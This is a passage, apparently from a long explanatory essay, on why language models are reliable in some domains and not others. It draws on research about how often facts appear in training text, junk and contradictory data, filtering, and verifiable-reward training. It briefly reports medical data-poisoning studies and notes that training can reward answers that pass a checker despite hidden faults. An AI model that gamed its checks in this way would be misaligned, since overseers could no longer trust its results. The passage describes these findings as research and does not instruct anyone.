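P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly literature. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 and is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality, and model size alone accounts for 42 percentage points of that.

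A tenfold increase in literature adds 0.46 to z, which multiplies the ratio of quality to its shortfall, q/(1 − q), by e^0.46, or 1.6. Ten times the parameters multiply it by e^1.48, or 4.4. How many points this buys depends on the starting point:

| Quality at the start | With ten times the literature | With ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 61% | 81% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

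Multiplying a model's parameters by ten raises predicted quality about as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by 1,650. Frequency still matters because topics differ in frequency by much more than models differ in size. OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works on climate change and 32 on rural dropout prevention. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 58% on climate change and 15% on dropout prevention. A user who first tried the model on climate change would badly overestimate its reliability at the same task on dropout prevention.

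DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested whose size is public, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though the coefficients they report give about 33 trillion. Both numbers are extrapolated far beyond the models they fitted. Kandpal and colleagues' similar estimates for BLOOM differ by a factor of a thousand, so it isn't wise to rely on any of these figures. Still, they suggest that making models larger is, by itself, an inefficient way for them to learn rare facts.

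Among the weakest models, Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which the service could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B gave a first author named Smith in all 24 topics. These models had learned the form of a reference from millions of examples but had not learned which references exist.

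### What the topic count measures

The main weakness of this study is its proxy for frequency. Nobody outside the companies can count how often a topic appears in the training text of most of these models, so Smith and colleagues used the number of works in OpenAlex. But that number also reflects how many different facts there are to learn. A thousand new papers on a topic may repeat old findings or add a thousand findings that each appear once, and only repetition counts as redundancy here.

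The task makes this worse because models could choose which references to give. A model asked for ten works on climate change can pick the ten most famous out of more than a million. Ten fully relevant references on rural dropout prevention would be nearly a third of everything in the index on that topic, although partly relevant ones earn half credit. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the number of acceptable answers.

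Citation counts avoid part of this problem, since each citation repeats the details of one particular work. The median reference that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models can recall less-cited papers, as one would expect if they need fewer repetitions to retain a paper's details.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that citations are a poor guide to what models know about a person. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognized by more than 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 citations were unfamiliar to three quarters of them. Citations and a related measure, the h-index, together explained only about 35% of the variation. Some of the mismatches arose because OpenAlex, the source of the citation counts, had credited people with the work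 of others who share their name. Li thinks that models learn about researchers mainly from tutorials, documentation and blog posts, which neither measure counts.

His questions about institutions and places show more directly that facts about a popular subject can still be rare in the training text. For obscure subjects, models got 30% of names and 26% of founding or opening years right. For prominent ones, they got 73% of names but only 47% of years. Most texts that mention a famous bridge give its name, but few mention when it opened. Similarly, a model that correctly describes a well-known statute to a lawyer may still get the date of its latest amendment wrong.

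### What larger models gain

Li's main purpose was to measure how knowledge grows with size. He wrote 1,400 questions whose answers nobody can deduce, in seven tiers of obscurity, and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The score is simply the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the tiers. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 points on average, but the gain varies a lot by tier:

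| Tier | Weakest reference model that knew the answer | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion parameters | 22 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size not public | 8 points |
| 7 | None of the six | 2 points |

Most models can answer questions about common facts, and hardly any can answer questions about the rarest, so model size matters most for the facts in between. This fits both the sigmoid and the smaller experiment on Wikipedia. But Li sorted the questions into tiers by which reference model could answer them, and this sorting creates part of the pattern. If a model with 235 billion parameters answers a question and one with 32 billion doesn't, accuracy on that question will naturally rise steeply between those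 sizes. The overall gain of 15.9 points is less affected by the sorting than the differences between tiers are.

Newer models hardly knew more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month after Li accounted for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have thus gotten much better reasoning out of the same number of parameters, but apparently have not fit more facts into them. However, the score counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so if newer models decline to answer more often, their scores may understate what some of them know.

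Limited storage capacity would explain the flat trend. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that the amount of information a model can memorize grows in proportion to its number of parameters. On this view, a model with limited capacity keeps the facts that appear often in its training text and loses the rest.

The largest models may have a different problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it when asked. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the missing part. To test recall, they asked questions without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they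 asked where Oasis played their first concert, and which band played its first concert at that venue. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four questions correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall about a quarter to a third of them without first writing out some reasoning. Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-read fifth. It could directly recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63% of the rare ones.

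Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that such models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare ones. It helped far less with facts they had not stored. Since none of the questions needed several steps, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple storage limit, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page is prominent by the standards of training text, while Li's hardest questions are about researchers with a few dozen citations. His questions also measure storage and recall together, so a model gets no credit for a fact it has stored but cannot recall. And a hundred-word passage gives clues, so some of the facts counted as stored may be good guesses. The small Gemma 3 models do have a storage problem,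 though. The one with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the one with 27 billion.

When a model has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it, it may answer correctly or incorrectly depending on how the user words the question. Reversing the question lowered GPT-5's direct recall from 83% to 74%, although models recognized the right answer just as well in multiple-choice form. A fact that appears in many texts is more likely to have been stated in both directions.

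### Recall, new proofs and long tasks

Repetition in the training text accounts well for uneven recall within a domain. The same model can be good at climate research and bad at rural education, or give a bridge's name but not its opening date. The evidence is less direct for differences between domains. A national statute that few people discuss online should be harder to recall than the behaviour of a popular programming language, and the results for Saudi and Thai law fit this. But nobody has counted how often either country's law appears in the training text of the models that failed on it, and the Saudi texts may differ in other ways, such as how many outdated versions are in circulation.

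Repeating a fact in the training text does little for tasks that don't depend on recall. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, got it right by spelling out the word letter by letter. R1 had a procedure for finding the answer, so it didn't need to have seen it more often. Miscounting coffee mugs, similarly, isn't a failure to recall a fact.

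New proofs are harder for this explanation to account for, because a new theorem's proof never appears in the training text. Under the singleton theory's original assumptions, which treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, a model should have almost no chance of producing a true statement that it never saw. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead suppose that existing knowledge makes a small set of candidates plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The ratio of discoveries to errors among the candidates that the model generates must then lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 10% chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for every nine errors.

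In experiments on materials science and gene regulation, training sets with more singletons (facts that appear only once) led to more discoveries. Singletons seem to make a model more likely to propose things it hasn't seen. That is a fault when the model is asked for a birthday, but an advantage when it is asked for a new material, provided that someone can identify the discoveries when errors outnumber them nine to one. Whether anyone can do so can't be inferred from how often facts recur in the training text.

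The more facts a task requires, the more likely a model is to get at least one wrong, so redundancy in the training text predicts that long tasks will be less reliable than short ones in every domain. Redundancy doesn't explain why a model can write a large new program, where the main difficulty is making thousands of familiar pieces work together.

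## How clean and consistent the training text is

Counting how often a fact appears in the training text treats every appearance as correct and ignores the rest of the text. But even in English Wikipedia, at least 3.3% of facts contradict another fact in the encyclopedia, according to *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025).

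If the training text about mathematics and software is cleaner than the text about law and medicine, that could explain part of the difference in reliability between these domains. "Clean" can mean four different things, and text that falls short on any of them could make a model less accurate, even on a topic that the text covers well.

- Little of the text is irrelevant. Advertising and product serial numbers use up training time and capacity that could have gone to statutes or drug doses.
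- Few statements are false. Each time a health forum repeats a myth about a drug, the myth becomes a little more probable.
- Sources agree with each other. Two reputable medical bodies may recommend different ages for starting a screening test, and the model then learns both.
- Statements stay true across time and place. A deadline for suing can be right in one state and wrong in the next, or right until the legislature amends it.

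Suppose a legislature cut such a deadline from six years to three in 2024, and the training text has 900 pages that give six years and 100 newer pages that give three. Every page was correct when written. A model that reproduces these frequencies will still give the old deadline nine times out of ten, unless dates in the pages and in the question help it separate the two. Clinical guidelines change in the same way. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of earlier reviews, lists obsolete knowledge and mismatches with current guidelines among the problems caused by outdated training text.

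### Junk text and how much a model can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on irrelevant text. The researchers trained models only on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because the researchers drew each fact at random from a known list, they could calculate how much information it contained. A birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, and a whole biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

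Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 appearances. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold roughly four million of the biographies in the training text. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more information than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

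Models seem to have much less capacity for storing facts when the training text includes other things to learn. In a further experiment, biographies of 100 million other people made up seven eighths of the training text. Most of these people never appeared more than once, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. This junk text was grammatical and contradicted nothing. The table compares how much the models stored about the people outside the junk text. The baseline is 100 appearances per person with no junk.

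| Other text in the training mix | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% (baseline) |
| Junk about 100 million people | 100 | about 5% |
| Junk about 100 million people | 300 | about 33% |
| Junk about 100 million people | 600 | about 67% |
| Junk about 100 million people | 1,000 | about 77% |
| Junk about 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | 100% |
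| Junk about 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | about 50% |
| Junk about 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

The model learned less from 1,000 appearances of each fact with junk in the training text than from 100 without it. Repetitive junk did no harm, so the damage came from the steady supply of new facts in the junk, not from the amount of text. The marker, a special token at the start of each useful biography, recovered much of the loss, although nobody told the model what it meant. It worked much like a web address that identifies a page as part of Wikipedia.

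More repetition can't always make up for dilution, though. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text already filtered for educational content. A model with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 25% of the text, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times in training.

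Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity predicts best, on average, if the capacity goes where it reduces errors most. Knowing someone's birthday helps only when that person comes up, while knowing a common phrase helps all over the web. Leaving out constants, memorizing biographies pays off when

r/N > (1 − r) × g,

where r is the share of biographies in the text, N is the number of people, and g is how much one more bit of capacity would improve predictions of the web text. Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns, so g is smaller for them and they start to memorize at lower shares. Discarding some of the people at random also helped, because it lowers N, and so did adding shorter versions of the biographies, which fit more facts into the same amount of text.

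Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on a small reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line. The 30% threshold doesn't apply to today's much larger models, but how often a fact appears is probably still not enough to predict whether a model will recall it, since the fact also competes with everything else in the training text.

### False and contradictory statements

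Models learn falsehoods through repetition too. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief in them rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100, but only to 32% with 500.

Even a small amount of misinformation in the training text can make a model less reliable on medical topics. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors but did not change their scores on standard medical benchmarks.

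How well a model copes with false statements depends on whether the errors resemble each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were scattered, so that each wrong solution was a random pick from about 12 possibilities. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. The measure was

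share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a solution, and the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%.

With scattered errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, so it favoured correct solutions slightly more than their frequency would suggest. Smaller models showed no such preference on these problems. With a single false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49%. Krestnikov then trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on a larger set:

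| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 96 to 99% |
| Scattered errors | 54 to 57% |
| One consistent false rule | 49 to 51% |

Contradictions did great damage in both cases, but scattered errors are less harmful than the shares suggest. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, each wrong solution gets only about 4%, so the correct one is by far the most probable. A consistent false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem, which gets the entire remaining 50%. When the 86-million-parameter models generated their most probable solutions, 53% were correct after training with scattered errors and 36% after training with a consistent false rule.

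When a consistent error is more common than the truth in the training text, the model usually ranks the error higher. With 60% of solutions following the false rule, the model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of comparisons, and with 80% it did so in 90%. But when inconsistent errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, it still ranked the correct solution higher in 36% of comparisons, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give.

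Factors other than consistency may also matter. One false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication in a derivation, left the correct solution with 56%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. The models were also small and trained on artificial mathematics, which makes them very different from the systems people use.

Models also use style as a clue to which source to follow. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 invented people, each with two incompatible sets of facts in different styles. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 64% of comparisons, and preferred well-spelled to misspelled text in 60%. The preference disappeared when the researchers added evidence that both styles agreed equally often with other texts, and reversed when novels agreed nine times as often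 as newspapers.

Models thus seem to favour text written in styles whose claims usually match the majority view. This may make them less likely to repeat an error from a misspelled forum post about a drug, but it can't help them tell a repealed statute from its replacement, because both are equally formal.

Contradictions can also make answers unstable. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, with contradictions about half of them. They also trained a second version of each model with the contradictions removed. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, both versions grew more certain of an answer through the middle layers. In the last eight layers, the version trained on contradictions became less certain again as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

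Uncertainty between conflicting answers greatly reduces reliability. If a model picks at random between two equally probable answers, one of them right, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries, but only a 6% chance of being right all four times. If the training text consistently gave the same false answer, the model would be wrong every time.

### What filtering and synthetic textbooks change

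Developers clean web text mostly by training a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, then keeping the pages that score highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) points out that a page's score depends on how likely the page would be in the good set, divided by how likely it would be in the raw web text. A page can therefore score well just by being unlike typical web pages.

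Stricter filtering generally made the models more accurate on school science questions, but often made them worse at predicting the good set itself. So the method seems to work by removing noise rather than by finding text that closely resembles the good documents. When the good set was a collection of mathematical web pages, very strict filtering lowered accuracy on the science questions, probably because the remaining text was too specialized.

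These filters don't check whether statements are true. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its "educational" score enough to pass a filter. A well-written page about an obsolete treatment could presumably pass as easily as one about the current treatment.

The benefits also vary by task. In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), a mixture of filtered educational text and good general web text gave the best average score on general tasks, but gains on MMLU-family tests of academic knowledge were close to zero.

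Another approach is to have a language model write cleaner text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared web text, rephrased web text and newly generated textbooks as training text for more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of training text, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same quality of prediction 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and generated textbooks alone were notably worse.

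The models trained only on textbook-style text did not do best, which suggests that tidiness was not the deciding factor. Kang and colleagues note that no single training set covered all the words that were common in the test texts, and a narrow set of textbooks may leave out much of what a model needs. Their main measure excluded code and mathematics, so these results can't show whether textbook-style text helps in those domains.

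How training text is arranged matters even if its content stays the same. In *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), researchers at Tencent and two universities generated 686,000 textbooks from existing documents. Training on whole books raised average scores by about one point compared with training on the same sections as separate documents. The sections were equally accurate in both cases, so a gain from "high-quality" text doesn't necessarily come from greater accuracy.

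### Buggy code and carefully edited statutes

Models write code well even though public code is full of bugs, which suggests that some kinds of error in the training text do less harm than others. Correct solutions to a routine programming task tend to be similar, while incorrect ones vary widely, so the bugs are closer to Krestnikov's scattered errors than to a consistent false rule. Programmers also usually run their code before publishing it, which removes many of the crudest mistakes.

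On this account, models should still repeat bugs that many programmers share, such as an insecure database query copied from one old tutorial to another. However, none of Krestnikov's experiments used code. AI developers also train models on programming tasks that a test suite can check, so the pretraining text may explain only part of their reliability at programming.

Lawyers edit statutes with great care, but models can still be unreliable about them. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes models that do well on bar exams but invent answers about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases. Rarity explains much of this, because careful editing does not make a text appear more often in the training data.

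Careful editing also doesn't prevent conflicts between versions. The training text may contain the current statute, three earlier versions, summaries of each and similar laws from other states. Because the earlier versions are well edited, everyone who quoted them gave the same rule, so an outdated rule is a consistent error, the kind models mostly fail to filter out. Labeling every page with its date and jurisdiction might help, because a model could then learn that the rules belong to different times and places and don't contradict each other. Allen-Zhu and Li's marker suggests that models can use such labels, though it identified useful text, not dates.

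Knowing the type of mistake would help to separate these causes. A model that cites a repealed article, rather than a nonexistent one, has probably learned something that used to be true. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* counted both kinds of mistake together for Saudi law, so its results can't show how much outdated text contributes to the errors.

### Whether cleanliness matters apart from repetition

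Clean text does not make up for a lack of repetition. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone, partly because a single snapshot contains few contradictions. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the text, but only 7.4% of all questions. Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on a much larger and more varied collection, scored 67% and 8.7% respectively.

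The LMEnt models learned common facts efficiently from Wikipedia, needing less than 5% as much training text as other models of similar size. But OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text, did better overall. It answered 13.9% of all questions, mostly because it recalled more of the rare facts, where more text helped more than cleaner text.

*PretrainRL* (2026) goes further and attributes factual errors to the uneven frequency of facts and to how pretraining works, not to noisy or polluted text. This is plausible for most facts, because contradictions affect a small share of the facts in Wikipedia, whereas Krestnikov's models saw a wrong solution for every problem. It is much less plausible for a recently amended law or a revised guideline, where outdated statements can easily outnumber current ones.

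False, contradictory and outdated statements do harm mostly by changing how often a correct answer appears relative to its strongest competitor. A model is much more likely to get a fact right if the training text has 1,000 correct mentions and 50 scattered errors than if it has 1,000 correct mentions and 2,000 that agree on an older answer. The harm from irrelevant text depends less on this ratio, because such text can prevent a model from storing even a fact that appears thousands of times without contradiction. Scattered errors also do slightly less harm than their frequency predicts, but the difference was only 5 to 9 percentage points when half the solutions were wrong.

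Mathematics has an advantage over law and medicine that has little to do with how carefully people write. A theorem proved in 1850 is still true everywhere, so the texts that have stated it since then reinforce each other. When a filing deadline or a recommended dose changes, older texts contradict newer ones. If this explanation is right, models should make more mistakes about recently changed rules than about equally well-documented rules that have stayed the same, and adding the date and jurisdiction to a question should help most with the changed ones.

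## Training on answers that can be checked automatically

Li measured open models and found that newer ones know hardly more facts than older ones of the same size, but reason much better. Better pretraining text doesn't obviously explain this, since it should have improved recall as well. During the same years, developers adopted reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Mathematics and software supply a huge number of problems whose answers can be checked automatically, while law and medicine supply fewer, so RLVR could explain part of the gap in reliability between these domains.

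### One round of training

A common form of RLVR repeats five steps many thousands of times:

1. Training software gives the model a problem, such as an equation to solve or a function to write.
2. The model writes several answers, often eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The software compares each reward with the average for the group.
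5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that better-than-average answers become more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the size of the adjustment depends on each answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and s is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The same calculation gives these values for other groups:

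| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

Training reinforces correct answers most strongly when they are rare. But if all eight answers are wrong, every answer's score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem, the probability that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, which is 99% for p = 50%, 8% for p = 1%, and less than 1% for p = 0.1%.

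The model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before RLVR can improve it on that problem. Rahman and colleagues had each model try every problem 16 times and kept only the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. Their smaller models failed all 16 tries on puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points), so they could train only the larger models on those puzzles.

This also makes RLVR a poor way to teach arbitrary facts. If a model guesses a birthday it has never seen, only about one in 46 groups of eight guesses will contain the right date. Rewarding the lucky guess would teach the model just one birthday. RLVR may still help with facts a model has stored but can't easily recall, since reasoning before answering helps with those.

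The checker can take several forms. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what code does without running it). For most of these, a program compared the model's final answer with an answer key. For code, the checker ran the model's program and gave a reward only if every test passed. Science answers varied too much in wording for simple rules, so the researchers used a small language model to judge whether an answer matched the key.

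Mathematics and code made up 79% of the final collection, even though the researchers set out to cover other areas. Their last filter, which removed problems that were too easy or probably mislabeled, discarded 24% of the remaining code problems but 89% of the science questions. The filter was stricter for science because both the questions and the checker were less reliable.

### The claim that checkability sets the pace

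In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, and a checker can mark a solution within seconds, mark many at once, give marks that closely track real quality, and rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them. He expected a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks.

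Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* (November 2025), where he said the important question is how far an AI can "practice" a task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). On tasks without these properties, models have to improve through generalization from other training or through imitation, which he considers weaker.

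Writing a function to pass a test suite meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, while arguing a case in court meets none of them. But a bar exam question with an answer key is as easy to check as a competition math problem. Because checkability varies from task to task within a domain, the thesis predicts wide gaps in reliability within law as well as between law and software. A gap between domains fits the thesis only if the more reliable domain has a larger share of checkable tasks, and even then commercial attention to software could produce the same pattern.

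Wei's evidence is weak. He observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have answers that are easy to check, and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that it is hard for benchmarks without such answers to become popular. A record almost entirely of checkable tasks can't show that models improve faster on these than on other tasks.

The thesis also relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one, which is true of a Sudoku but not in general. Wei himself points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to find out whether it has exactly two prime factors.

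One answer to this objection is to require evidence along with the work. Whoever multiplied the primes can reveal them. Someone who claims that the Riemann hypothesis is true could be asked for a proof that Lean can check, since nobody could grade the claim alone. A reviewer who can't understand a tangled program can ask for a clearer one.

Automatic checking works much less well when the claim is that something is absent. One working attack proves that a program is insecure, but proving that it is secure requires ruling out every possible attack. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a minute, but has to search far more widely to confirm that no later case overruled it. Training makes the problem harder because it favours any answer that passes the check, including answers with faults the checker can't find.

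A better version of the thesis is that training is easiest when good answers come with evidence that is easy to check. Wei points out that people can create some of that evidence in advance by writing answer keys and test suites. More answers in law and medicine could therefore become checkable, but experts would have to do much more of this preparation, and some questions would still have no answer key.

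### New ability or more consistent ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new ways of reasoning or makes it more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models more consistent. They compared models before and after RLVR on problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, allowing up to hundreds of tries per problem. The trained models did better on a single try, but with enough tries the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 tries per question scored about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after.

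The same trade-off appeared during a training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. A breakdown by problem shows how both can happen. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B solved more Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer 10 or 20% of the time, but the number it never solved also rose.

To test whether the original model only seems to catch up because it eventually guesses the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its right answers to very hard problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, it had done so for five of six, but six problems are too few to settle the question.

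In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider guessing a much bigger problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct.

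On ordinary pass@k, the original Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with its RLVR-trained version. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 tries. It gained less on two easier mathematics tests and nothing on Minerva. Unlike the problems it was trained on, many Minerva questions concern physics and need free-form answers.

A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning, although the researchers also read doubtful cases. Their programming results don't depend on this judge, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full test suite by luck. RLVR raised pass@k on most versions of the LiveCodeBench programming test, even with many tries. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other models on the same family of tests, so the outcome probably depends on which problems developers use for training and how long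 they train.

Cheng and colleagues found gains in pass@k on Zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out who lives in which house. Such puzzles are probably rare in pretraining text, so RLVR may help more on tasks that pretraining covered less, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at them. RLVR seems mostly to make models more consistent, but it can also enable them to solve some new problems. Nearly all this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the question for larger models, because it also depended on expert guidance and on Lean.

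Consistency alone may disappoint people who want to know what AI could eventually discover, but it is the main benefit for reliability. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems before training. After training, it has a 95% chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 20% | 76% |
| Pass@256 | nearly 100% | 80% |
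| Pass^4 | 0.2% | 65% |

The model can solve fewer problems in principle, but it is now far more useful to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Consistency could also explain why models seem so much better at mathematics than at law. A pretrained model might solve a mathematics problem and a legal problem once in five tries each. If RLVR raises the success rate to 95% on the mathematics problem but leaves it at 20% on the legal one, users will see a large gap in reliability even though the underlying abilities were similar. Neither group of researchers reported pass^k, so they didn't measure this effect directly, but the shift from occasional to near-certain success on Minerva fits this explanation.

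### Transfer between domains

If practice in mathematics also improved legal and medical reasoning, the shortage of automatic checkers in law and medicine would matter much less. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing 18 open models that had undergone reinforcement learning with the models they started from. They used 16 benchmarks, including tests of law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

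Individual models varied widely around these averages. Accuracy fell in eight of the 18 models even in their own domains, and the average gain there would disappear without two programming models, which gained 25 and 30 points. Outside programming, one of these two lost 23 points and the other gained 24, although they belong to the same family.

Some of the changes probably have little to do with reasoning. After training on finance, one model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The test's answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing would score about a third. Most of the model's answers, before and after training, must have been in a form the scoring program didn't accept.

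Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained about 11 points in mathematics and 6 in code. They lost 0.3 points on the tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking, which looks more like a lack of transfer than harm.

Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and a third on 40,000 questions from other subjects.

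| Training problems | Mathematics | Code | Law, medicine, finance and fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Improved | Improved | Worse |
| Code | No clear transfer | Improved | Worse |
| Other subjects | Improved | About the same | Worse |

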